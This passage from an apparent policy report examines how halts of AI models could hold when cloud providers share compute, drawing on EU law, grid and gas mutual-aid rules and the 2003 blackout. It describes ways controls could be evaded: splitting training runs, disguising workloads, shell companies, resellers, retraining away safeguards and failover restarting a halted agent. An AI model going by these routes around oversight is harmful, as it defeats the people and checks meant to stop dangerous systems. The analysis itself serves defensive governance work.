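Other governments have to rely on laws with different purposes. The U.S. Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under export-control law, which governs foreign access to a technology. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require companies to stop generating illegal content when they find it, and let regulators suspend a service in serious cases. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that Britain's code of practice for frontier AI is still emerging and has no statutory force.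 The American and Chinese rules can also stop a model quickly, but they too work mainly through the company that offers it, so a compute provider that only hosts the model may never receive an order.

### Laws that help customers leave

While these powers are meant to take models out of service, other European rules help customers keep their workloads running elsewhere. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers. The old provider can require at most two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to help the customer move its data and applications while keeping the service running. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The new provider must cooperate in good faith, but the Act does not require it to accept the customer.

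These deadlines are too slow to help in an outage, but they could matter after a suspension. The switching rules have no express exception for customers with halted workloads, and the data a customer may take could include the weights of a halted model. To withhold the weights, A would need another legal ground, such as a court order forbidding the transfer. Halt orders should therefore state which files the customer may still collect. A hospital should be able to get its patient records back even if the model that used them has to stay off.

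Banks and other financial firms have stricter duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must write and test exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. Their contracts for these services must also require the old supplier to continue the service for a transition period while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. A firm that has done this properly already has much of what a restart requires.

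DORA has no express exception for halted models either, but it leaves room for one. The bank's exit plan has to protect functions such as processing payments or checking for fraud, and DORA gives the bank no right to keep a particular model. The bank could plan to fall back on an older model or on its staff.

DORA also lets national supervisors, as a last resort, require banks to suspend their use of a critical technology supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks. In November 2025 the European supervisors put AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft on the list of critical suppliers. If a supervisor told banks to stop using provider A because of its poor security, the banks would have to move their workloads to provider B or run them in-house, and a pact would help both the supervisor and the banks. A halt register would therefore have to distinguish an order against A's service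 from an order against the workload. If it recorded only "stopped by order of a supervisor", B could mistake the banks' workloads for ones that had themselves been ordered to stop.

### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. As securers, they protect model weights and other valuable files from theft. As record keepers, they record who used how much computing power, which investigators can consult after an incident. As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether their reports about their workloads are true. As enforcers, they limit or withdraw access. When a workload moves under a pact, the receiving provider takes over all four roles from the original provider, usually with less information about the customer.

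A typical provider can cut off a customer much more easily than it can stop one particular model. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible to cut off an account, which providers already do routinely. They judge that a provider can't currently target a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Providers normally promise not to look, and many customers would leave if they did.

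A provider can still learn a lot from billing and maintenance records. In 2024, according to Heim and colleagues, a frontier training run would have had several recognisable features:

- The customer rents tens of thousands of AI chips with fast connections between them.
- The chips are busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks.
- The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns, because each works on a part of the same model.
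- Little data passes between the cluster and the internet.

Inference usually looks different from training. Requests arrive from outside and answers go back, and the load rises and falls with the number of users. Each copy of the model works mostly on its own, so servers running different copies exchange little data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and report that providers often already collect this kind of information to improve their services.

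Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. They warn that the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves under fairly uniform conditions, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large workloads, of which 10 are frontier training runs. A classifier that is wrong 5 percent of the time would find nine or ten of them but also flag about 50 others, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. An alarm could justify asking the customer questions, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic halt.

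The patterns that distinguish training from inference also change. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers, which can look a lot like inference. A customer could also disguise a run, for instance by sending meaningless traffic to the internet or using the chips less efficiently. Heim and colleagues expect this to be expensive for a run that already costs tens of millions of dollars, but a customer whose run has been halted might be willing to pay.

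### Counting computation when a run changes provider

Some rules depend on how much computation a training run has used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. To estimate this, a provider multiplies four numbers:

*operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak actually achieved × seconds of use*

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a format commonly used for training. If 40,000 chips ran for 90 days at 34 percent of that speed (their utilisation), they would perform about 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of around 60,000 chips for the same period and utilisation. The provider can get the number of chips and hours from its billing records, so it only has to estimate utilisation. It can improve that estimate with measurements of power use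 or counters inside the chips, again without reading customer data.

The result is an upper bound, because the customer might have divided the chips among several smaller jobs. It also covers only one provider, so a customer can stay below a threshold by splitting a run across providers, as Kryś and colleagues feared.

A pact could produce the same result without anyone intending to evade the rule. Suppose a rule applies above 10²⁶ operations. A training run has used 7 × 10²⁵ operations when A's site floods, and B completes the run with another 5 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the threshold, but neither provider's records show it.

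Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of computation as well as the total. B might then notice that the customer was using enough chips to pass the threshold within a few months. A simpler option is for A to send B its running total along with the workload. Sharing only this number should limit the concerns Heim and colleagues raise about trade secrets and competition law when providers share customer data. But A may be unable to send anything during an outage, so it would be better to store the total with each checkpoint, in a form the customer can't alter.

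They also offer a reason not to worry too much about deliberate splitting. If each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, and the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide its next run among more than ten providers. Few companies have enough chips, so it would be hard to find that many. This argument is fairly convincing for the largest runs, but a run only slightly above the threshold could be split between two providers.

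Even a perfect count of training computation would miss some dangerous workloads. Ansari notes that a developer can improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer or try each problem many times. None of the American, British and European regimes in the survey attaches duties to this computation.

### Controls built into chips and data centres

An alternative to trusting providers and their records is to build limits into the hardware. Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of more than thirty measures for halting AI development. Data-centre controls, such as kill-switches for chips or limits on the connections between them, get the highest rating, meaning no technical hurdle remains. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting the public release of models also get the highest rating. Location tracking and usage limits inside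 the chips get the lowest, because they lack working prototypes or important parts of them are still undefined.

Barnett and colleagues also give a low rating to monitoring or restricting workloads through software, warning that it may be easier to subvert than other methods. This seems to conflict with Heim and colleagues' view that providers can easily cut off accounts. They probably differ because Heim and colleagues assume a provider that wants to comply, while Barnett and colleagues are planning for a worldwide halt that some governments and companies might try to evade. A pact among willing providers is closer to the situation Heim and colleagues assume.

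*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of measures to stop any training run above an agreed amount of computation. The technical measures would limit what chips can do. The paper also proposes a registry of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, export controls and limits on chip production.

These laws and proposals were not written with compute-sharing pacts in mind, so they don't address whether each limit would still hold after a workload moved from provider A to provider B.

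| Proposed control | How it works | Would it still hold at provider B? | Estimated development time, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows down after a set amount of computation until an authority renews its licence | Only if the authority also withholds licences for B's chips | Within a year |
| Fixed sets | Chips can exchange data quickly only within a small group | Only if B's chips have the same restriction | Less than a year |
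| Model locking | Chips encrypt the weights, and only authorised chips can run the model | Yes, unless an overseer authorises B's chips | 1 to 5 years |
| Compute caps with receipts | Chips record how much computation went into a model and stop at a limit | Yes, if B's chips can read the receipts | Several years |

The two measures that could come soonest restrict the chips, so moving a workload to other chips can get around them. If an authority halted a training run by refusing to renew the licences at A, the run could continue on the reserve chips at B, which might have most of their licensed computation left, until B's licences ran out too. Offline licensing would also be slower than OpenAI's 35-second stop, because a chip keeps working until it uses up its allowance.

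Compute caps would work better with the receipts that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, following an earlier proposal by Petrie and others. Each chip would attach a record of the computation so far to every intermediate result it passed on. Anyone could then trace the finished weights back to their random starting point and add up the total. If B resumed a run from A's checkpoint, the receipts would come with it, and B's chips would continue the count from where A's stopped. This would solve the problem of the flooded site. Without receipts, a customer could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap.

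Model locking would be the most direct way to enforce a halt at B. An oversight body would hold the decryption keys, and B could not run a model until that body had authorised B's chips. For failover to work, the body would have to authorise the chips before the emergency. It would then have to cancel that authorisation whenever somebody halted the model, and also cancel access on chips that had already decrypted the weights. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking does not stop the original developer from misusing its own model.

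They see fixed sets as a stopgap at best, because newer training methods need much less bandwidth between machines.

Al Ramiah and colleagues took the time estimates in the table from papers published in 2024, and the longer ones assume that chip makers agree to redesign their products. The proposals also focus on training, but limiting training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. For the next few years, a pact would have to rely mainly on providers' own controls over accounts.

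### The off-switches that AI companies already offer

Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, relying mainly on documentation published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. One is an off-switch. A full version would let a company slow or suspend a customer's access, retire a model and, in a catastrophe, shut down the whole platform.

Each of the four companies offers only part of this. Under Anthropic's usage policy, the company's safeguards team can limit a customer's access, then suspend it, and finally terminate it. OpenAI tells customers in advance when it plans to retire a model. AWS and Google have standard procedures for withdrawing a service, and Google's additional terms let it revoke access to certain powerful models, including Mythos and Fable.

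Much of this is unsuitable for an emergency. A retirement with several months' notice gives customers time to move elsewhere, but a halt may have to take effect before they can. Anthropic's escalation comes closest to a halt, but it would not stop an Anthropic customer from using another company's model for the same purpose. Ansari's account of the off-switches includes no arrangement for one company to warn the others.

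Ansari considers the off-switch ready for use against ordinary misuse by users and when the company running the model cooperates. The survey then tests each measure against twelve kinds of adversary, combining four roles with three levels of resources. The off-switch is adequate against two of them, partly adequate against five, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other three. One of the two it is inadequate against is a state that runs a model on its own machines, where no company can switch the model off.

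The other is a well-resourced adversary that retrains a model to remove its safeguards. Ansari deliberately scored this case harshly. Retraining can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a cloud provider can still suspend the account running the model. The more a safeguard depends on the model's own behaviour, the less B can rely on it when a customer brings an altered copy.

A move between providers can also remove safeguards by accident. Ansari found that the four companies each filter harmful output differently. AWS sells a filter that customers configure themselves, Anthropic filters on its own servers, OpenAI provides a separate service that customers have to call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for several categories of harm. If a customer runs an open-weight model behind A's filter, and failover software starts the same model at B without an equivalent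 filter, the model will answer requests that A would have blocked. A may have allowed the workload only with the filter in place, so B would need to know about such conditions as well as outright halts.

### Identity checks, resellers and shell companies

B can act on a halt order against a customer only if it can recognise that customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. Both would also have had to find out who ultimately owned or controlled these customers, and to report the customers that trained very powerful models. The proposal exempted domestic customers, a gap that Heim and colleagues wanted to close for the largest users.

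The government never took that step. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the rules on AI training, in January 2025. A 2021 order supports the general identity checks, but no final rule appears to have followed. American providers must still obey sanctions and export controls, so they have good reason to know who their customers are, but otherwise they largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to check.

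If a pact let provider B accept provider A's customers on the strength of A's checks, every member would in effect adopt the weakest check in the group. Suppose ten providers join, and nine of them have strict checks. A customer that could not pass those checks could open an account with the tenth provider, and when that provider had an outage, the pact would entitle the customer to machines at one of the others. To prevent this, the pact would need a common minimum standard, or B would have to run its own check on customers that wanted more than a small amount of capacity.

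Shell companies are a problem even for careful providers. If A suspends a company and its owners register a new one, the old name in the halt register won't identify the new company. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers use the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning a report on the people behind a company. They consider this manageable because few customers need enough chips to train a frontier model. These checks would be far too slow and expensive for everyone who wants to run a finished model on two servers.

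When a customer buys compute through a reseller, the reseller holds the account with B. B sees only the reseller's total use and may not know that the customer exists, much as Google saw Railway rather than Railway's users. A customer suspended by A could therefore come back through a reseller at B. If the reseller is a member's customer with failover rights, all its workloads would move to another member in an emergency, including any that should have stayed off. A pact could require resellers to pass on halt orders and name the customers affected, but B would have to trust them to do it.

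B may sometimes have reason to doubt A as well. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI or Amazon with Anthropic, has an incentive to help it conceal violations. In a pact, such a provider might be tempted to report that a partner's halted model was stopped by an outage. There is no sign that any of these companies has done so, but the incentive is a reason to let someone other than A enter halts in the register.

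### Borders and open-weight models

An order from one country's court or regulator may not bind a provider in another. Heim and colleagues worry that strict rules in one country would drive risky projects to places with weaker ones, and they regard international agreement as essential. Moving a project abroad currently takes some planning. Failover software could do it in minutes, and it would normally choose a site with free chips and a fast connection, regardless of which country's orders apply there. If A had halted a model in France under French law and B had spare machines only in Singapore, the software might restart the model in Singapore even though no one intended to evade the law.

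Open-weight models are even harder to halt. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw one, but withdrawal does not affect copies that others have already downloaded. Barnett and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to restrict the release of dangerous models. Ansari notes that no company can monitor a downloaded model that someone runs on their own computer.

In a cloud, B at least controls the machines, but it would still have to recognise the model among its customers' private files. Hundreds of customers may have copies, none of them under suspension, and there may be no developer that could identify those customers.

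Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect declarations from large customers about their workloads. A pact could require every displaced customer to name the models it runs before B starts them. A company that values its account would probably answer truthfully, especially if all members would suspend it for a false answer, but someone who had gone to the trouble of setting up a shell company would lie.

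B might later be able to require a customer to prove which model it is running. Some modern chips have a protected area where a customer can run a program that B can't read, while the chip certifies which program it is. The customer could use this to prove which model it was running without revealing its data. Altering a banned model would evade this check as easily as it evades file fingerprints, but if B used a list of permitted models instead, any altered model would fail. Ansari expects certified inference to be feasible within two to three years, but none of the four surveyed companies yet offers it through its ordinary model service.

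A list of permitted models would also shut out many harmless customers. Companies routinely adapt open-weight models, and somebody would have to approve each adapted version as a new model. B could apply the requirement only to customers who wanted thousands of chips, but then a dangerous model that fits on two servers would get through.

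## Mutual aid between energy systems: when help may be asked for, and for whom

Checks on customers and models help provider B decide whether it may run a workload. A compute-sharing pact must also specify when provider A may ask for help and which of A's customers should receive it. Electricity and gas networks have had written rules on both questions for years.

### Repair crews and reserve power

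Electricity companies help each other in two different ways. One is to lend repair crews after a hurricane. Line workers drive in from other states and work under the direction of the damaged company, which pays for them. Its customers stay with it and wait for power to return. The computing equivalent would be for B's engineers to help repair A's data centre, which would not restart anything on B's machines.

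Companies also lend power, which is much closer to sharing compute. In North America, organisations called balancing authorities keep electricity supply and demand equal from moment to moment, each within its own area. They hold reserves, mostly generators that can raise their output within minutes, in case a large power station fails. Some form reserve-sharing groups, whose members hold reserves jointly and send power to any member that loses a plant.

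Each member can then hold less in reserve than it would need alone, like the five providers that shared spare chips in the earlier example. Like those providers, the group runs short if two members have a disaster at once.

A reliability coordinator oversees the grid across a wider region that often includes many balancing authorities, and can order them to act to keep the system stable.

### How a grid operator calls for help

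Reserve sharing deals with a sudden loss. A shortage can also last for hours or days, as when demand in a cold spell exceeds what the available plants can produce. Operators then follow *Emergency Operations*, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) approved the standard's fourth version, EOP-011-4.

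Each balancing authority has to write an emergency plan, and the reliability coordinator has 30 days to review it. The coordinator checks how the plan fits with those of other authorities and whether the plans depend on one another. This could reveal that two authorities are both counting on the same neighbour's spare plant. A compute-sharing pact would need a similar review, because A and a third provider could each be relying on the same reserve at B.

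Only the reliability coordinator can declare an energy emergency alert, either on its own initiative or at the request of the balancing authority that is short of power. The alert has three levels, and the coordinator can go straight to a higher one if conditions are bad enough. If the coordinator fails to declare an alert when a balancing authority faces an actual or potential energy emergency, NERC puts the failure in its most severe class of violation.

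At level 2, the authority in need tells other authorities and power traders what it requires, and updates its coordinator at least once an hour. A coordinator that hears of an emergency must notify the other operators in its region and the neighbouring coordinators within 30 minutes. Coordinators whose regions have spare power then work with the coordinator whose region is short, "as appropriate".

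The standard does not oblige neighbours to deliver any particular amount of power. A firm obligation has to come from a contract, such as a reserve-sharing agreement. Without one, the balancing authority is in much the same position as a compute provider whose pact says only that others will help "where capacity allows".

At level 3, coordinators can also consider raising the safety limits on power lines to bring in more electricity. They need the agreement of the transmission operator whose equipment would be affected, and the higher limits normally last only as long as the level 3 alert. Supporters of waiving know-your-customer checks in an emergency might cite this as a precedent, but if B waived its checks, much of the risk could fall on people outside the pact who had never agreed to it.

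Once the balancing authority can again meet both its demand and its reserve requirements, it asks the coordinator to end the alert, and the coordinator informs the others.

### Which supplies an operator cuts before neighbours help

A balancing authority that is short of electricity can't rely on its neighbours alone. Its emergency plan must cover, where applicable, public appeals to use less electricity, requests to government agencies for energy savings, and cuts in the utilities' own consumption. The plan also covers interruptible customers, often factories, which pay less for electricity because they have agreed to let the operator cut them off in a shortage. Customers without such an agreement are called "firm".

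In its *Operating Procedures* (2022), the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, matches its emergency steps to NERC's alerts.

| Alert level | The area's situation | What MISO does |
|---|---|---|
| None yet, but MISO has issued a warning | Reserves may soon be too low | Stops non-firm exports, which it has a right to interrupt, and schedules all available outside supply |
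| 1 | All available generation is in use | Tells generators to start plants that are offline |
| 2 | The area can't meet its expected demand but still has its minimum reserves | Starts demand-management programmes, uses reserves, buys emergency energy and appeals to the public |
| 3 | The area can't keep its minimum reserves | Cuts off firm customers in rolling outages |

MISO cuts interruptible customers through its demand-management programmes at about the same stage as it buys emergency energy, though the order is unclear from its summary. NERC requires a balancing authority to use these programmes, as far as its agreements allow, before it requests a level 3 alert, when the operator may have to cut off firm customers. By the time MISO buys emergency energy, it has stopped its non-firm exports and sought ordinary imports, but it has not had to black out any firm customers.

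Spot customers are a cloud provider's nearest equivalent to interruptible power customers. They pay less because the provider can take their machines back. The provider may also use many chips itself, since companies such as Google and Microsoft train their own models. If a pact followed the same order as the grid, provider A would have to use these chips for its displaced customers before asking provider B for emergency capacity.

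Suppose A loses a site with 100,000 chips, as before, but has 30,000 chips elsewhere in use by spot customers and another 30,000 running its own research. If A reassigns all 60,000, it needs 40,000 chips from B instead of 100,000. B has 20,000 idle, so it would have to free another 20,000 rather than 80,000. A would be reluctant to interrupt its own training runs, but it could hardly expect a rival to displace paying customers while those runs continued.

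In extreme cold, NERC requires balancing authorities to leave critical gas infrastructure out of their programmes for interruptible customers. Many power stations burn gas, so cutting electricity to the equipment that supplies it could make the shortage worse. For the same reason, neither A nor B should free chips or servers by stopping anything the recovery depends on, including the halt register.

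### Checking that the need is real

Under NERC's standard, the reliability coordinator decides whether to declare an alert, but this isn't always an independent check. MISO is both the balancing authority and the reliability coordinator for its area, so one part of the organisation can certify a need that another part has reported. Compute providers compete with each other, so they would have more reason to insist on a certifier outside A.

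Members can also check one another. Northwest Power Pool's *Energy Emergency Plan* (2020) describes how more than twenty organisations that run balancing authorities, including some in Canada, respond when they expect a shortage. A small technical group estimates how much of the region's demand can't be met by power plants in the region. Members then hold conference calls to discuss the shortage and check whether everyone has done all they can. The plan acknowledges that some may not have taken every measure expected of them.

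To help each other, companies have to share information that could be commercially valuable. The Northwest Power Pool keeps operating data confidential in a secure store. Federal rules also limit what staff who run the power lines can tell colleagues who trade electricity. Companies can suspend these rules in some emergencies, but may then discuss only what is needed to relieve the shortage.

Cloud providers would need a similar barrier between operations and sales. If provider A told provider B which large customers had just lost service and how many chips each one needed, B's sales staff could use that information to try to win those customers.

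### Gas for a neighbour's households

In an extreme gas shortage, the European Union can require a country to cut off gas to its own factories to keep homes warm in another country. This duty under Article 13 of Regulation 2017/1938 is called solidarity. It applies between countries connected directly or through a non-EU country that doesn't restrict the flow.

A government can ask its neighbours for help only if it has declared an emergency, used every market-based measure and every measure in its emergency plan, and still cannot supply its "solidarity protected customers". It must send an explicit request to the European Commission and the connected countries, describe what it has already done, and promise to pay fair compensation promptly.

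A country can ask a neighbour to cut off its own gas users only to supply "solidarity protected customers". These are households on the gas distribution network. A country can add essential services such as hospitals and emergency services, and district heating systems to the extent that they heat homes or these services. The regulation's broader category of "protected customers" can also include schools, public offices and small businesses. A country can protect these users from shortages at home, but it can't ask a neighbour to cut off its own users for them.

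Suppose country X normally needs 60 units of gas a day for solidarity protected customers and 40 for everyone else, but a pipeline failure leaves it with 45. X has to cut off all its other users and is still 15 units short. Its neighbour Y must then reduce supply to its own factories and other unprotected users by up to 15 units, as far as the pipelines and safety allow. X must ensure this gas reaches its protected customers. If X had 70 units, it could supply all its protected customers and would have no right to solidarity gas, even though its other users would still be 30 units short.

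Either country can exempt certain gas-fired power stations if cutting them off would severely damage the electricity system or the gas supply.

If several countries could help, X looks for the best offer, weighing cost, speed, reliability and the variety of its supplies. The helping countries are supposed to pay users to reduce consumption voluntarily before they resort to compulsory cuts. X's payment covers the gas and other reasonable costs, which can include damages for the factories that Y cut off. The countries also have to avoid compensation terms that would encourage companies to wait for compulsory cuts. A compute pact could create a similar problem if B earned more from emergency capacity than from ordinary rent, because B might hold chips back until A was desperate.

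The country in need declares its own emergency. The Commission then has up to five days to check whether the declaration was justified. If it concludes that it wasn't, the neighbours' duty to help ends immediately, even if the government that declared the emergency disagrees. The duty also ends as soon as that government declares the emergency over.

A check afterwards may be enough for gas, because a wrong decision mainly leads to financial losses and some lost production in Y. But if B started a halted agent and learned five days later that it should not have, the agent might already have caused the harm the halt was meant to prevent.

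### A rule with little record of use

No country requested solidarity in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Solidarity and certain aspects concerning gas storage* (2025), and there appears to be no public record of a request in any other year. In April 2026, when a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz was disrupting liquefied gas supplies from the Gulf, the mechanism still doesn't seem to have been close to use. EU Reporter's *Gas Coordination Group confirms EU preparedness for the upcoming summer season* (2026) reports that the Commission and EU countries saw no immediate risk to gas supply.

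The evidence that solidarity would work therefore comes mostly from plans and exercises. The Commission ran a table-top exercise in November 2024 and judged the latest rules effective, but found that countries needed clearer procedures and better contracts. The exercise was a weak test because nobody had to cut off a real factory in winter. Grid operators have much more experience with NERC's alerts, which they have declared in many heat waves and cold spells.

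Countries were also supposed to settle the technical, legal and financial terms of aid with their neighbours by December 2018, but by March 2025 they had signed only nine of the forty expected agreements. Those without an agreement still had a duty to help, but they would have had to improvise the arrangements during a crisis. EUR-Lex's *Gas supply security in the EU* explains that standard rules have covered them since January 2025. A compute-sharing pact should include default prices and terms from the start, because rival companies could easily take as long to agree as these governments did.

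The rules may soon change again. On 2 December 2026 the Commission proposed combining the EU's gas-supply and electricity-crisis rules in one regulation, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, enerji arz güvenliğini güçlendirmek için yeni kurallar önerdi*. Each country would prepare a single crisis plan covering both gas and electricity.

### Applying these rules to compute

Gas solidarity depends on the user's needs, whereas MISO's procedures distinguish between customers mainly by contract. Neither system gives everyone who has lost supply an equal claim to a neighbour's help, which makes a firm promise of help much easier to keep.

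Suppose hospitals, emergency services and similar users were using 10 percent of the 100,000 chips that A has lost. B could serve all of them with half of its 20,000 idle chips, without displacing anyone. The pact's priority rules would have to define this group, and customers would no doubt lobby to join it.

A narrow group would also make the pact less useful to anyone trying to get around a halt. A developer whose frontier training run had been stopped would have no claim on B's reserve, because patients' lives don't depend on the run. A hospital that used a halted model would belong to the protected group, but B should still not run that model.

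Certification would be harder to copy for compute. A coordinator could confirm that A had lost a site and count the missing chips, which would prevent A from inventing an outage to get cheap capacity. The certificate would not show why a particular workload had stopped. In the opening example, A's cooling failure was real, but its list of displaced workloads still included the halted agent. B would therefore need a separate check of each workload, in addition to the site's certificate.

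Certification need not delay help much, because the coordinator and B could check both the outage and any halts while B finds chips and loads customers' software, which would often take more than half an hour. Failover software can redirect users in a couple of minutes, whereas a NERC coordinator has half an hour just to pass on the news of an emergency. But a pact would mainly serve customers without a standby. Those who have prepared one can switch to it straight away, just as members of a reserve-sharing group on the grid can send power after a plant fails without waiting for an alert.

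### Why a grid doesn't need to know who uses the power

When a balancing authority imports 500 megawatts, its neighbour needs to know how much power to send, when, and over which lines. It doesn't need to know who will use the power, because electricity is uniform and the import mixes with the rest of the supply. But a workload is a particular program with its own abilities and instructions, and it may itself be the source of the danger.

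Users of electricity also stay where they are. Suppose a utility disconnects a house because its wiring could start a fire. A week later the region runs short of power and imports some from a neighbouring region. The house stays disconnected, because the imported power would have to pass through the switch the utility opened. The neighbouring region's grid operator can't reconnect the house by accident and doesn't need to know it exists.

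Under a compute-sharing pact, the customer's workload moves to B's machines. The controls A used to stop it remain at A, so B has to stop it again or refuse to start it. This is the main reason a compute pact requires rules that mutual aid between grids does not need.

NERC's standard and the EU's solidarity rule set detailed tests of need and priority, but neither tests whether a user is dangerous. If a rogue AI were running in a data centre during a shortage, imported electricity would help keep the centre running, as it would any other firm customer. The local utility could still cut off the building, and extra power from neighbouring systems would not restore its supply.

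Even the gas rule's categories only describe what users need. A factory that passed as a hospital would get gas that should have gone to someone else, but if a customer passed off a halted agent as hospital software, B would restart the agent and might give it priority over harmless work.

Grid operators also have a stronger reason to help than compute providers do. The generators on a connected grid run in step, so a severe shortage in one area can disturb the supply in others. At level 3, NERC therefore requires the area in need to remove any undue risk to the wider grid, if necessary by cutting off its own customers. An outage at A, however, would usually leave B's machines running normally and might bring B new customers, so B's incentive to keep its promise would have to come from payment and the hope of similar help in future.

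A pact could keep more of the grid's protection if B lent machines to A instead of taking over A's customers. A's control plane would run the borrowed machines, so A's suspensions and halts would still apply to them, much as the utility's open switch does. Google may already use SpaceX's chips in a similar way under their lease. B would still have to obey any order addressed to it, and would want a way to cut off the machines if something went wrong.

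This would work if a fire or flood destroyed one site but left A's control plane running elsewhere. It would not help if the control plane was down, as Railway's was in May 2026. B would then have to use its own control plane, and would need another way to find out what A had halted.

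## Load shedding: who is cut first, who gives the order and who may reconnect

When neighbouring grids can't supply enough electricity, a grid operator has to disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding. Power companies have to decide in advance who may order it, which customers to disconnect first and when to reconnect them. Members of a compute-sharing pact have to make the same decisions about workloads.

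### Why a falling frequency forces a cut

A grid stores very little electricity, so its generators have to produce as much as customers use at every moment. In North America the large generators turn in step and produce a current that alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz). If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the difference comes out of the generators' spinning energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

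Running too slowly can damage a generator, so protective devices disconnect it below a certain frequency. The grid then loses its output, so the frequency falls faster and more generators disconnect. Operators shed load to stop the fall before generators start disconnecting.

In manual load shedding, people make the decision:

1. The operator works out how many megawatts (MW) the grid is short and tells each local utility how much to cut.
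2. Each utility opens switches on enough local circuits, skipping those that serve listed essential users such as hospitals.
3. If the shortage lasts, the utility reconnects these circuits after a while and cuts others, so that nobody is without power for long. These are rolling blackouts.
4. When supply recovers, the operator tells the utilities how much they may reconnect.

A sudden failure can leave no time for this, so utilities also install devices that measure the frequency and cut preselected circuits without an order, which is called automatic, or underfrequency, load shedding. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, it generally starts at 59.3 Hz and continues in steps as the frequency falls. The last step comes just above 57.5 Hz, where generators would disconnect themselves. At the time of the task force's inquiry, NERC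 required regions to be able to shed at least 25 to 30 percent of demand this way.

### The 1,500 megawatts that nobody cut in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a local problem in Ohio turned into a blackout across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, lost a power plant at 1:31 pm. Its control-room alarms failed shortly after 2:14 pm. Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three of its main power lines shut down after touching trees, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

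According to the task force, by about 3:46 pm only cutting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of what FirstEnergy's customers were using, might have averted the blackout. The task force warned that 3:46 pm may already have been too late, but its modelling suggests that a cut at any time before 4:05:57 pm, when another main line failed, could have prevented the blackout. An earlier cut could have been smaller. In the models, shedding 500 to 1,000 MW before 3:41 pm would have kept that line in service.

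FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and written procedures to cut customers off, but for most of the afternoon they didn't know they had an emergency. Without working alarms, they had to rely on phone calls from neighbouring companies and power plants. One operator suggested that the trouble was "somebody else's problem". Staff who received important clues rarely passed them on to colleagues, and none of the operators had trained for an emergency on a simulator.

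FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, MISO, couldn't step in because its monitoring software had not worked properly for most of the afternoon. The immediate danger was overloaded lines and low voltage, but nobody had installed devices around Cleveland and Akron to shed load automatically when the voltage fell.

After 4:05:57 pm the failure spread faster than people could respond, and within about six minutes most of the affected area was dark. Automatic shedding cut more than 22,000 MW in Michigan, New York, Ontario and New England, about fifteen times what Ohio had needed to cut. This couldn't stabilise the grid, partly because power was swinging violently and many generators had disconnected too early.

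A provider's staff could be in the same position as FirstEnergy's operators if they had full authority to stop an agent but didn't know it was misbehaving. Providers need both manual and automatic ways to stop a job because either can fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. They also need to choose the right signal to trigger the automatic shutdown. Some devices in Ohio responded to low frequency, but they didn't act until the cascade was under way.

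### Protection for whoever orders the cut

The task force recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators, both companies and individuals, from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines. It also wanted officials to say publicly that such a cut is not a sign of operator failure. It feared that operators might otherwise hesitate to shed load because of possible lawsuits or retaliation.

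The report contains little evidence that this fear caused the blackout, since FirstEnergy's staff mostly didn't realise they needed to act. The recommendation would matter more to an operator who sees the danger and has to choose between risking a blackout and cutting off customers, who will certainly complain and won't see any blackout that the cut prevented.

An engineer at a compute provider would face a similar choice. At the rate in SpaceX's lease to Google, 100,000 chips cost more than $1 million an hour. An engineer who stops a training run of that size because of an alarm may have to justify the cost the next day, perhaps without proof that the alarm was real.

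The task force's version of this protection is usefully limited to people who follow guidelines approved beforehand. A pact could similarly protect a provider that obeyed a valid halt order or followed an agreed procedure, but not one that stopped a competitor's customer on a hunch. Members could waive claims against each other by contract and write similar waivers into their customers' contracts, but protection against claims from anyone else would probably require legislation.

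NERC also made FirstEnergy develop the ability to cut 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order from MISO or its own operator. Legal protection would have been of little use without this ability, because the company could operate few of its customer circuits remotely and its existing plan relied on sending staff out to switch them.

### How Texas cut off its own gas supply

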